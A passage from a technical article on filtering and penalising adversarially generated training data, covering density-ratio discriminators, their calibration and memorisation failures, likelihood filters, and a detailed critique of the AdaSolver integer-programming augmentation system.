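Grover and colleagues describe a milder version that raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. In the worked example, this turns the adversary's distribution into a bell curve centred on 2 − 2α. The centre stays at 2 with no weighting (α = 0), moves to 1 at α = 0.5, and returns to 0 with full weighting (α = 1). The curve keeps its shape, including the tail of hard examples. A designer can therefore set the amount of distribution shift directly, whereas a threshold reduces the shift only by cutting off the hardest examples.

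A system can also combine filtering with weighting. *RAG-VisualRec* (2025), a recommendation system that uses generated film descriptions, first discards poor descriptions and then weights the rest by an estimated density ratio, with upper and lower limits on the weights.

### Perfect correction removes the adversary

With exact ratios, the weighted average loss on the adversary's examples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,L(\theta,x)\right]=\int p(x)\,L(\theta,x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[L(\theta,x)\big]$$

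The adversary's distribution q cancels out, leaving the average loss over the real data, which ordinary training already minimises. Exact rejection sampling has the same result because the examples it keeps follow the real data distribution p. In the min-max objective, the adversary chooses q to raise the loss, and the correction removes the effect of that choice.

Azadi and Grover and their colleagues wanted this because their generators were supposed to imitate the data. Perfect correction can still supply extra ordinary examples, which help when real ones are scarce, as results on Omniglot show. But a generator trained only to imitate the data would supply them more efficiently. A filter for adversarial examples is useful only if it corrects part, but not all, of the distribution shift, and the derivation does not determine how much it should correct.

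### Discriminators that memorise the dataset

All of this assumes that the discriminator has learned the true ratio. In practice it learns from a finite dataset, and with enough capacity it can memorise which examples are real. It then gives low scores to anything new, including examples that follow the data distribution, so no useful new examples pass the filter.

In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10. The discriminator's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on its training images but fell below 30% on held-out ones. The gap kept widening even when the GAN was trained on the full dataset.

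Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, measured the problem by comparing average scores, taken before conversion to probabilities:

$$r_v=\frac{\text{training average}-\text{held-out average}}{\text{training average}-\text{generated average}}$$

If the discriminator's average outputs are 2.0 for training images, 0.5 for held-out real images and −1.0 for generated images, r_v is 1.5/3.0, or 0.5. An r_v of 0 means the discriminator scores held-out real images like training images on average, and an r_v of 1 means it scores them like generated images. Anyone who can hold out some real data from training can run this check on a filter before using it.

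Both teams remedied this by randomly altering the discriminator's images, for example by shifting them or changing their colours. Karras and colleagues got their best results from strong alterations when they trained on 2,000 photographs of faces, but every type of alteration made the results worse when they trained on 140,000. The images must also have the same kinds of alteration when the discriminator scores them. When Zhao and colleagues altered images only while training the discriminator, it correctly classified over 90% of altered images but fewer than 10% of unaltered generated ones.

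*Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) reports that GANs still deteriorate rapidly when data are scarce. A filter is less exposed to this problem than a GAN, because a designer can train its discriminator briefly and stop when held-out accuracy starts to fall, as Azadi and colleagues did. But adversarial augmentation appeals most to people with little data, whose discriminators will memorise the training set soonest.

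### Distributions that barely overlap

When an adversary has moved far from the data, the discriminator can very easily separate its examples from real ones, but the density ratio becomes harder to estimate. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, find that estimates typically work well when the KL divergence between the distributions is below about 20 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) and are often badly wrong above that.

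In the worked example, the KL divergence is the average of 2 − 2x over the real data, which is only 2 nats. For images, small shifts in each number can be enough to reach 20 nats. If an adversary shifted each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the numbers were independent and normally distributed, the divergence would be 61 nats.

A discriminator estimates very small ratios poorly because they barely affect its loss. A generated example with an estimated ratio r adds log(1 + r) to the loss, which is about 0.0001 for a ratio of one in ten thousand and practically zero for one in a billion. The loss is therefore almost the same for both estimates, although they differ by a factor of 100,000. More data helps very slowly. In Rhodes and colleagues' test with a very narrow and a very broad bell curve, the sample had to grow exponentially for the error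 to fall linearly.

Their remedy is to build a chain of intermediate distributions and multiply the ratios between neighbours:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}$$

Here p₀ is the data distribution and p_m is the adversary's distribution. The method creates examples from the distributions in between by blending real examples with generated ones in varying proportions. It then trains a classifier for each neighbouring pair of distributions, and the classifiers share most of their network.

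Adding one intermediate distribution, N(1,1), to the worked example splits the ratio into two steps. The ratio of N(0,1) to N(1,1) is e^(0.5−x), the ratio of N(1,1) to N(2,1) is e^(1.5−x), and their product is e^(2−2x), as before. Each step has a divergence of only 0.5 nats. If the adversary had moved to N(10,1), the divergence would be 50 nats in a single step, but still only 0.5 nats in each of ten one-unit steps.

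A weakness of the method is that each classifier trains on its own pair of neighbours but must then score examples from anywhere along the chain. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments and suggest that sharing parameters helps. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) tackles the same problem with a single multi-class classifier.

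An inaccurate ratio estimate matters less for a hard threshold than for importance weighting. A threshold depends only on which side of the cut-off an example falls, and a discriminator that separates the two distributions easily will usually get that right. Importance weighting uses the ratio itself, so an error of a factor of 100,000 carries over into the training weights. But when an adversary has moved the generated examples this far from the real data, the threshold will reject almost all of them.

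### Unequal class sizes and poor calibration

The formula for the best score assumes equal numbers of real and generated examples. An adversary can produce any number of examples, so designers may easily end up with more of those. With n_p real and n_q generated examples, the correct conversion is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{n_q}{n_p}\cdot\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$$

With 1,000 real examples and 9,000 generated ones, a score of 0.5 means a density ratio of 9. In the worked example, a designer who overlooked this and set the threshold at 0.5 would keep 2% of the adversary's output instead of 16%. *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026), which picks simulations for training a model of physical equations, avoids the need for this correction by putting equal numbers from both sources into each training batch.

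Poor calibration is harder to spot. A discriminator is well calibrated if 70% of the examples it scores at 0.7 are real, and likewise for every other score. Suppose an overconfident discriminator doubles every log-odds value, ln(D/(1 − D)). In the worked example, a threshold of 0.1 would then keep 33% of the adversary's examples instead of 54%, and a threshold of 0.7 would keep 11% instead of 8%. Only a threshold of 0.5 would keep the same examples as before. According to *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), discriminator-based sampling relies heavily on a near-optimal discriminator, which is hard to guarantee in practice.

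Even simple ratio estimates can have the wrong scale. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Density Ratio Estimates* (Gondara, 2017) compared samples of 100 handwritten digits. For two samples of real digits, where the correct ratio is 1, the estimate averaged about 1.3. It was 1.83 when real digits were compared with slightly altered ones, and 20.7 with strongly altered ones. These estimates rank the comparisons correctly, but a fixed cut-off of 1.2 would have rejected the real digits. When only one real digit was compared with a sample of 100, the estimate averaged 6.5.

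Setting the threshold on held-out real examples avoids much of this problem. Smutny's discriminators often gave both correct and mislabelled images a score of 0.99, so Smutny removed the conversion to probabilities and set each threshold at the average score of separate real images. The filter then caught every altered digit once the alteration was strong enough. But a threshold set at the average will normally also reject around half of all real images.

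A more lenient rule accepts any example that scores higher than the lowest 5% of held-out real examples. In the worked example, this puts the threshold at 0.22 and keeps 36% of the adversary's output. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so unequal class sizes and overconfidence don't affect it. The designer also knows how much of the real data the filter would reject.

### Artefacts

A filter can reject good training examples even when the density ratio is estimated correctly. Grover and colleagues found well-formed generated characters near the bottom of their ranking, and they suspect that details such as a tiny blurry speck marked them as generated. If real characters never have such specks, the true density ratio is close to zero, but the speck doesn't affect whether the character would make a good training example. A discriminator measures how easily an example can be told apart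 from real data, which depends on more than whether the example is valid.

*Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) trains its filter only on real images, so the filter cannot learn generation artefacts. The filter is an ordinary classifier fitted to a generative model's internal features of those images, and it keeps the synthetic images that it labels with high confidence. But an adversary's best examples often make classifiers unsure, so a confidence filter would tend to remove them.

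### An adversary that changes after the fit

A discriminator estimates the density ratio between real data and the output of the adversary it was trained against. Adversarial training keeps changing the adversary, so a discriminator that isn't updated gradually becomes less accurate.

If the adversary in the worked example moves on to N(3,1), a perfect new discriminator with a threshold of 0.5 would accept x up to 1.5. The old one still stops at 1, so it is too strict and keeps 2% of the examples instead of 7%. An outdated discriminator does more harm when the adversary starts making a different kind of change. If the adversary used to add noise to digits and now closes the tops of 4s, a discriminator trained to detect noise may pass all of them.

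Goodfellow and colleagues update the discriminator in alternation with the generator, and note that it stays near its optimum only if the generator changes slowly enough. *SecretFan* (2026), which produces synthetic records to protect privacy, retrains in stages. It collects the generated records that the discriminator classifies as original and uses them as starting points for generating more. Once the discriminator does no better than guessing, or the collection is as large as the original dataset, the system trains a new discriminator on the original and collected records. It repeats this until the synthetic records are useful enough for the task.

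*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) trains a discriminator once to tell real records from artificially constructed ones, and can leave it fixed during generation. The score then compares each record with the artificial class rather than with the generator's current output, so its meaning stays the same throughout generation. According to the paper, the score is not an absolute probability of plausibility, because it depends on the composition of the artificial class and on the class proportions. If the artificial records do not contain the kind of flaw that an adversary later finds, the fixed discriminator may miss it.

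### Filters based on likelihood

A more direct idea is to train a generative model on the real data alone and discard any example it gives a low likelihood (probability density). This filter would never go out of date, because it doesn't depend on the adversary.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that filtering by likelihood can fail completely. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle pictures, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where lower means more likely. Over the 3,072 pixel values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density around 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. A threshold loose enough to keep most real CIFAR-10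 pictures would have kept nearly all the house numbers.

The same happened with two other types of generative model, and with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

A region can have high probability density and still contain almost no examples. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) explains this with a bell curve in many dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about √3072, or 55, standard deviations away. The region around the centre is so small that it holds almost no probability. An all-average image, a featureless blur, would get a higher likelihood than any real example.

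In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) build on the fact that models never generate the simple images to which they assign such high likelihoods. They argue that data often vary in far fewer directions than there are pixels, and that density can be very high around such data while the total probability stays tiny. Their detector therefore combines the likelihood with an estimate of how many directions images can vary in near the example. It matches or beats other detectors built on the same models, but *Resultant* (2024) still describes the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved.

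A discriminator is usually the better choice for an adversary's output, because it would easily learn to recognise house numbers that the adversary kept producing. It has no such advantage with flaws absent from its training examples.

### Selecting by use instead of realism

Some recent systems give realism a smaller role. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studies medical data, where repeated training on synthetic examples tends to erase rare findings. Its filter keeps the synthetic images closest to real ones but chooses real images that are far from the others, in a fixed mix of 25% real and 75% synthetic. The unusual cases therefore come from real patients, which is sensible where such cases exist, but the method does not try to generate hard examples.

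*Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) selects synthetic examples by their gradients instead of a realism score. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters, and the method compares this with a running average of the gradients from real data. Batches with moderate agreement go into training whole, and the method checks the others example by example. Because it uses the current model, the selection changes as training proceeds. A harmless speck should have little effect on the selection, since it barely changes the gradient.

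These systems select from ordinary synthetic data, not from the output of an adversary optimized for high loss. Agreement with the average real gradient may also be a poor way to judge hard examples, because an example that teaches the model something most real examples do not will often move the model's parameters in a different direction.

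## A complete system: hard instances for an integer-programming solver

AdaSolver, which Liu and colleagues built for planning and scheduling problems, combines an adversary, a realism penalty and a discriminator filter. After the adversary alters a problem, an expert program recomputes the right answer, so no altered problem keeps an outdated label, as can happen with adversarial images like the 4 that became a 9. The filter and the penalty therefore only have to handle distribution shift and problems that have no solution.

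### Integer programs and branching

An integer program asks for the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of linear constraints, when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose three towns, A, B and C, each need a fire station nearby. A station at site 1 would serve A and B, one at site 2 would serve B and C, and one at site 3 would serve A and C. Let x₁ be 1 if the planners build at site 1 and 0 if they don't, and likewise for the other sites. The problem is then

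$$\min\; x_1+x_2+x_3 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+x_3\ge 1,\;\; x_1+x_2\ge 1,\;\; x_2+x_3\ge 1$$

This is a set covering problem, one of the four families of generated problems on which Liu and colleagues tested AdaSolver. If fractions were allowed, the cheapest plan would be half a station at every site, at a cost of 1.5. The solver handles such fractions by branching, which means it picks a variable with a fractional value, say x₁, and splits the problem into one subproblem with x₁ = 0 and another with x₁ = 1. The cheapest plan in each costs 2 and needs no fractions, so the search ends.

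Large problems need thousands of branchings, and the choice of variable strongly affects the solving time. An expert rule called strong branching tries every candidate variable and scores it by multiplying the increases in minimum cost in its two subproblems. In the example, each site scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The rule produces small search trees but is slow because it solves two extra problems per candidate.

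AdaSolver's target model is a neural network that learns to imitate this expert with a fraction of the computation. Its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the variable the expert would choose. A hard instance (a single problem) is therefore one on which the network predicts the expert's choice poorly, and it may still be quick to solve. Liu and colleagues also built a version that uses reinforcement learning, without an expert. Its gains were mostly smaller, and the figures below are for the imitation version.

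### Masking part of a graph

The networks process each instance as a graph, with a node for every variable, a node for every constraint, and an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. The fire-station problem has six nodes and six edges. Numbers attached to the nodes and edges give the costs, bounds and coefficients.

The adversary is another graph network that gives each node and edge a probability of being masked. The system then deletes a fixed share of them and turns the graph back into an integer program. Deleting a constraint lifts a restriction, and deleting a variable makes a resource unavailable, both of which happen in real scheduling.

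In a problem as small as the fire station example, a small deletion can make the problem trivial or infeasible. Without the constraint for town C, a single station at site 1 is enough, and the solver has nothing left to branch on. Without sites 1 and 3, no station can serve town A. Real instances can lose more constraints and variables before this happens. The set covering instances used for training have 500 constraints and 1,000 variables, so masking 1% of the constraints removes five.

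Liu and colleagues set the share separately for each family. They used 1% of the variables for combinatorial auctions and as much as 5% of the constraints for maximum independent set, a problem about choosing unconnected points in a network. For set covering, the appendix gives 3% of the constraints and 1% of the edges, but the comparison of different shares lists the same result under 1%.

Deletion is all or nothing, so the adversary cannot compute a gradient through it, as an image attack can with pixel values. It learns by trial and error instead, making one decision and receiving one reward per instance. The team used proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that can reuse earlier trials. When they trained the adversary with a simpler method, the average solving time on set covering problems of twice the training size rose from 73.78 to 104.30 seconds, which was slower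 than the 95.57 seconds without augmentation.

Masking begins in the tenth epoch, or round of training. From then on, in each round the system masks 100 of the 10,000 set covering instances, runs the expert on them and collects 5,000 of the expert's branching decisions. The target model then trains on 10,000 decisions from original instances and 2,000 from masked ones. Masked instances supply only a sixth of the training data, which already limits the damage that bad ones can do.

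### The reward and the filter

For an original instance G and its masked version G̃, the adversary's reward is

$$r = \big[L(\tilde G)-L(G)\big]-\beta\,d(G,\tilde G)-\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}[\tilde G\ \text{infeasible}]$$

The first term is the rise in the target model's loss. The second is the realism penalty, where d is the distance between the two instances in the model's internal features and β is normally 0.01. The last term is minus infinity if the masked instance has no solution and zero otherwise, so a rise in loss can never make up for infeasibility.

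An earlier version of the paper subtracted β times the discriminator's score instead of a distance. A high score means an instance looks real, so the formula as printed rewards the adversary for making instances look less real, though by no more than 0.01. The main set covering results are identical in the two versions, so at least one of the printed formulas probably does not describe the runs that produced them.

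The discriminator, a third graph network, scores each masked instance between 0 and 1, and the system trains only on instances that score above 0.5. Liu and colleagues added this filter because their adversary tended to produce instances that were extremely easy or hard and might have lost the structure of the original problem. However, the published pseudo-code trains on every masked instance, so it is unclear whether the adversary is still rewarded for instances the filter discards.

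### A linear loss gives no density ratio

Liu and colleagues train the discriminator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[1-D(x)\big]=1+\int \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,D(x)\,dx$$

Here x is a whole instance. With cross-entropy, each threshold corresponds to a density ratio. The loss above is instead linear in D, so its minimum on the interval from 0 to 1 is at one of the ends. The ideal score is therefore 1 where p is larger than q and 0 where q is larger than p, so it doesn't measure how much larger one density is than the other.

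Every threshold between 0 and 1 would then keep the same instances. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a perfect discriminator trained with cross-entropy keeps 54% of the adversary's output at τ = 0.1 and 8% at τ = 0.7. One trained with the linear loss would keep 16% at both thresholds.

Real discriminators give scores between 0 and 1 because training stops early and a network's output cannot jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary. The linear loss is also slow to correct confident mistakes. If a discriminator with a sigmoid output gives a masked instance a score of 0.99, the gradient at the sigmoid's input has size 0.99 with cross-entropy but only 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 with the linear loss. A score of 0.6 or 0.8 therefore mainly reflects how far training got, so there is no reason to expect a threshold that works in AdaSolver to work elsewhere.

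A perfectly trained discriminator would make this filter useless. Every set covering instance in the training data has exactly 500 constraints, so an instance with five deleted has 495. A discriminator that could count constraints would reject every such instance, however useful it was for training. The same is true of the auction problems, which all have 500 variables before masking. Instances pass the filter only because the discriminator does not detect this difference, perhaps because graph networks of this kind are better at detecting local structure than at counting nodes.

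### Solving times

Liu and colleagues trained on small instances and tested on these and five larger sizes. SCIP, a leading open-source solver, did everything except choose the variable. They stopped each run after 900 seconds. Most runs on the larger sizes hit that limit, so they compared the primal-dual integral instead. This is the gap between the value of the best solution found so far and the best value the solver has not yet ruled out, added up over the whole run, and lower is better.

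The table gives averages for set covering. The first two rows are in seconds and the others are primal-dual integrals.

| Constraints | SCIP's own rule | Network, no augmentation | Network, random masking | AdaSolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (training size) | 10.98 | 9.25 | 6.13 | 6.28 |
| 1,000 | 87.62 | 95.57 | 85.01 | 73.78 |
| 2,000 | 7,152 | 7,310 | 7,299 | 7,079 |
| 3,000 | 11,495 | 11,899 | 15,604 | 10,691 |
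| 4,000 | 14,757 | 16,067 | 18,496 | 14,453 |
| 8,000 | 23,564 | 23,787 | 24,254 | 21,793 |

Without augmentation, the network beat SCIP's own rule only at the size it had trained on. AdaSolver beat both at every size, and across all four families it solved instances of the two smallest sizes 17% to 37% faster than the network without augmentation.

The gains on larger instances were uneven. In facility location (choosing where to build warehouses), AdaSolver lowered the primal-dual integral by 35% at the fourth size, but SCIP's own rule did slightly better at the largest size. In maximum independent set, the network without augmentation did slightly better at the third and fourth sizes and almost the same at the two largest.

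AdaSolver also helped when training instances were scarce. With only 100 set covering instances, augmentation cut the network's time on problems of the training size from 13.41 seconds to 7.35, which is faster than the 9.25 seconds it took after training on 10,000 instances without augmentation. On problems with 1,000 constraints, however, AdaSolver trained on 100 instances took 238 seconds, while the ordinary network trained on 10,000 took 96. It is encouraging that the system worked with 100 instances, because a discriminator with so few real examples could easily have memorised them and rejected everything else.

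The improvement was smaller on a collection of real industrial problems. The collection has 98 problems for training and 20 for testing, with an average of almost 50,000 constraints each. AdaSolver lowered the primal-dual integral by about 6%, from 45,483 to 42,579, but the average solving time rose slightly.

### Random masking

Liu and colleagues also tested random masking, which deleted the same share of each graph as the adversary but chose the parts at random. On instances of the training size, random masking did as well as the adversary. It led to slightly faster solving in three of the four families, and in set covering it accounts for the whole improvement from 9.25 seconds. Mounsaveng and colleagues found something similar with photographs, where most of the benefit came from varied images and searching for hard ones added little.

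Random masking did much worse on larger instances, which suggests that varied training data alone doesn't prepare a network for them. On set covering problems with 3,000 constraints, its primal-dual integral was 31% higher than with no augmentation. On auction problems three times the training size, solving took 465 seconds on average with random masking, compared with 196 without augmentation and 178 with AdaSolver.

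This comparison is the paper's best evidence for using an adversary, but the two versions may differ in more than the adversary. The paper counts the discriminator as part of the augmentation policy and does not make clear whether the random version kept this filter. If it didn't, some of AdaSolver's advantage on large instances could come from filtering out bad masks rather than searching for hard ones.

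It is also not obvious why masking, which makes training instances slightly smaller, should help with larger problems. The paper's generalisation bound assumes that augmentation brings the training distribution closer to the test distribution. Liu and colleagues suggest that masking may instead help by breaking symmetry. Real-world instances are highly structured and symmetrical, so training data contain many structures that graph networks cannot tell apart. Deleting a few parts of an instance makes the data more varied.

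### How strict the filter and the penalty should be

Liu and colleagues varied the threshold τ and the penalty weight β one at a time. The table gives the average solving time for set covering at the training size.

| Threshold τ | Seconds | Penalty weight β | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.53 | 0.001 | 7.30 |
| 0.3 | 7.79 | 0.01 | 6.28 |
| 0.5 | 6.28 | 0.1 | 7.82 |
| 0.7 | 10.77 | 1.0 | 9.97 |

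Both series have their best value in the middle. The most lenient settings still beat the network without augmentation, which took 9.25 seconds, but the strictest were slower. This mostly holds on larger instances too. AdaSolver did worse than no augmentation at every size with β at 1.0, and at every size except 1,000 constraints with τ at 0.7.

The harm done by a strict setting is harder to explain than a lack of benefit would be. If a strict filter rejected everything, the network would train on the original data alone and take about 9.25 seconds. Perhaps only a few masked instances pass, and the network sees the same narrow selection repeatedly in the masked sixth of its training data. A large β could narrow the selection in a similar way, because the adversary still has to delete its fixed share and would learn to delete whatever changes the features least. Random masking took only 6.13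 seconds, much less than the adversary took with β at 1.0.

The other explanation is chance. A solver's running time can change a good deal with the random seed alone. Each average covers 32 instances with three solver seeds each, but these seeds don't show how much the result would change if the team retrained the network. The paper gives no spread for either sweep. The gap between 6.28 and 10.77 seconds is probably too large to be pure noise, but the gap between 7.30 and 7.82 seconds may well be noise.

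Liu and colleagues also varied the share of the graph that the adversary masks. For set covering, masking 1% was fastest at the training size, averaging 6.28 seconds against 7.09 at 2%. It also gave the lowest primal-dual integral at every larger size. They conclude that AdaSolver beats the ordinary network when the share is at most 4%. That limit is slightly too high, because at 4% AdaSolver's primal-dual integral was higher than the ordinary network's at three of the four largest sizes.

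Auction problems gave a different result. Masking 1% was again best at the training size, but masking 4% was best at the two largest sizes. At the largest, the primal-dual integral was 1,968 for 4% and 2,107 for 1%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the right amount of distribution shift depends on how far the test problems are from the training problems. A designer who tested only at the training size would have chosen 1%.

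### No run without a filter

None of the experiments used the adversary with the filter switched off. The closest setting is τ = 0.1, but the linear loss pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so many masked instances may still score below 0.1 and be discarded. Liu and colleagues do not report what share of the instances passed at each threshold. Without these figures, the threshold sweep supports the claim that strict filtering is harmful better than the claim that filtering is necessary.

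A more basic question is why AdaSolver was faster when its search trees were mostly larger than those of the network without augmentation. A better branching rule normally saves time by producing a smaller tree. On set covering problems with 1,000 constraints, AdaSolver explored 4,361 subproblems in 73.78 seconds, while the unaugmented network explored 3,913 in 95.57 seconds. On auction problems three times the training size, AdaSolver explored 39,557 in 178 seconds, while the unaugmented network explored 11,710 in 196 seconds.

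Liu and colleagues conclude that AdaSolver spends less time on each subproblem. Its network has the same design as the baseline's, so choosing a variable should take equally long with either. AdaSolver's choices may lead to subproblems that are quicker to solve, but the same pattern would appear if the computer had been busier during the baseline runs. AdaSolver's network also agreed with the expert less often than the baseline's on some large instances where it did better, for example 62% of the time against 72% on auctions of the fourth size. Its advantage therefore seems to come from something other than better imitation, which the paper does not explain.

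The results are also limited because all four families come from standard generators. *FRONTIERCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the reported progress in learned solvers is based on small synthetic benchmarks that lack the structure and scale of real problems. This makes AdaSolver's one test on industrial problems especially valuable, even though it has only 20 instances.

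### Other solver research

Liu and colleagues applied the same method to two other decisions inside the solver. On auction problems of the same size as those used in training, it reduced solving time from 2.05 to 1.76 seconds when the network chose cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten the problem), and from 2.66 to 1.99 seconds when the network chose which subproblem to examine next. They also let the adversary add variables and constraints instead of deleting them, which worked about equally well.

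No other team seems to have published a test of AdaSolver's filter. *RoME* (2025) cites the paper but approaches generalisation differently, with a mixture of specialised networks that predicts solutions across several kinds of problem.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for the filter by restricting the changes. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler et al. (2022) designed changes to logic puzzles and travelling-salesman problems that let them work out the new correct answer without running a solver. They found that, with these changes, a sufficiently expressive network avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This fits the view that much of the trade-off in image models comes from changes that make an example's label wrong.

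*Dynamic Stratified Contrastive Learning with Upstream Augmentation for MILP Branching* (2025) avoids running the expert again. Some of its training problems are rewritten versions of the originals, for which strong branching gives exactly the same results. Others have slightly altered coefficients but keep the old labels, although the best choice may have changed. Small random changes should rarely make such a label badly wrong, but an adversary that maximises loss would select the changes that do.

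RAISE, a system by Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to improve solving rules. It tests the rules on hard instances that a separate search finds within a fixed distance of the training instances. Earlier methods of this type became up to 19 times worse under distribution shift, while RAISE continued to perform well on all five distribution families tested. The distance limit replaces a discriminator filter, which would need retraining, but somebody still has to choose the distance.

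In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) generate hard instances for learned solvers that optimize several objectives at once, then train the solvers to be more robust. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) trains language models to write problems, using feedback from a solver. It aims for problems that are hard to solve, whereas AdaSolver's adversary looks for problems on which one network's output differs from its expert's. Instance generators are now common enough to need their own benchmark, *Are Your Generated Instances Truly Useful?* (2025).

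## Putting the limit in the adversary's reward

A filter leaves the adversary's goal unchanged. A realism penalty changes the goal, so that the adversary chooses its distribution q to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[L(x)\big]-\beta\,d(q,p)$$

Here d measures how far q is from the data distribution p, and the weight β sets how large the penalty for that distance is. Each value of β corresponds to some limit ρ in the min-max objective, but which ρ depends on the loss.

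In statistics, distributionally robust optimisation means training a model against the worst distribution in a set. The set is hard to choose. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) point out in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it must be large enough to contain the distributions the model will meet, but that too large a set contains some on which no model can do well. The distance measure d determines what the set contains.

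### What each limit permits

If the real data follow N(0,1), as in the earlier worked example, and the loss equals x, an adversary with no limit would push x towards infinity.

Suppose first that d is the KL divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the adversary's examples. The reward then rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q}{p}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*),\qquad q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{L(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

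where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in q* add up to 1. Only the last term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals q*. The adversary therefore does best by multiplying the real density by e^(L/β). For the bell curve this gives

$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{x/\beta}\;\propto\;e^{-(x-1/\beta)^2/2}$$

which is N(1/β,1). With β = 0.5 the result is N(2,1), the adversary from the earlier example. Its average loss is 2 and its divergence is 2 nats, for which it pays 1.

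A designer can instead cap the ratio q(x)/p(x) at some number c, so that the adversary can't make any example more than c times as common as it is in the real data. The adversary's best strategy is then to use the full ratio on the highest-loss examples until the probabilities add up to 1, which gives exactly the worst 1/c of the real data. With c = 10, the adversary produces real-looking values above 1.28, and their average loss is about 1.75, the highest the cap allows.

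A cap of 10 keeps the density ratio p/q at or above 0.1, the same condition that an ideal discriminator filter imposes at a threshold of 1/11. That filter keeps 56% of the examples from N(2,1), and their average loss is 1.30. The capped adversary reaches 1.75 because it spreads its probability over the tenth of the data with the highest loss, whereas N(2,1) puts much of its probability so far into the tail that the filter rejects it.

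The Wasserstein distance puts a price on moving examples. If moving an example from x₀ to x costs half the squared distance, the adversary moves each one to the point that maximises

$$x-\frac{\beta}{2}(x-x_0)^2$$

which is x₀ + 1/β. The whole curve shifts to N(1/β,1), the same distribution as under the KL penalty. The two penalties agree here only because the bell curve has some density everywhere. They differ sharply on a dataset with just three equally common values, −1, 0 and 1.

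| Limit | Result for the bell curve | Average loss | Result for the values −1, 0 and 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | N(2,1) | 2.00 | 2%, 12% and 87% on the same values | 0.85 |
| Ratio cap, c = 10 | The real data above 1.28 | 1.75 | Everything on 1 | 1.00 |
| Wasserstein penalty, β = 0.5 | N(2,1) | 2.00 | Equal shares on 1, 2 and 3 | 2.00 |

On a finite dataset, the KL penalty and the cap can only change how common existing examples are, because q/p is infinite wherever p is zero. This makes them a soft form of hard example mining. They permit new examples only if p is a model that gives unseen examples some probability, as in the language-model systems described later. Under the Wasserstein penalty, the adversary produces the values 2 and 3, which are not in the data. A designer wants this when the model must handle conditions missing from the data, but nothing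 in the data shows that a 3 could ever occur.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the loss. If every loss doubles, the KL-penalised adversary moves from N(2,1) to N(4,1), while the capped one still produces the worst tenth of the data. So an adversary with a fixed β drifts back towards the data as the target model's losses shrink. If the loss grows as x² instead of x, neither penalty limits the adversary when β is 2 or less, because the gain from moving outward grows at least as fast as the penalty. The cap of 10 would still hold the average loss to about 4.4.

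*Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems* (Wang, Glynn and Ye, 2013) allows only distributions under which the observed data would have been reasonably likely. With finitely many possible outcomes, this is a limit on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the real data. It stops the adversary from dropping ordinary examples. A distribution containing only the worst tenth of the data would violate the limit because it gives the other nine tenths zero probability.

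### Rules without a price

Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. For some failures designers therefore set an infinite price. AdaSolver's reward does this for problems that have no solution. Volpi and colleagues do it for labels, with a cost of moving from one labelled example to another of

$$c\big((z,y),(z',y')\big)=\tfrac12\lVert z-z'\rVert^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}[y\ne y']$$

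where z and z′ are the target model's internal features for the two examples. The first term is a price and the second is a hard rule. In practice an infinite term gives a search no gradient to follow, so their method enforces the rule by never touching the label.

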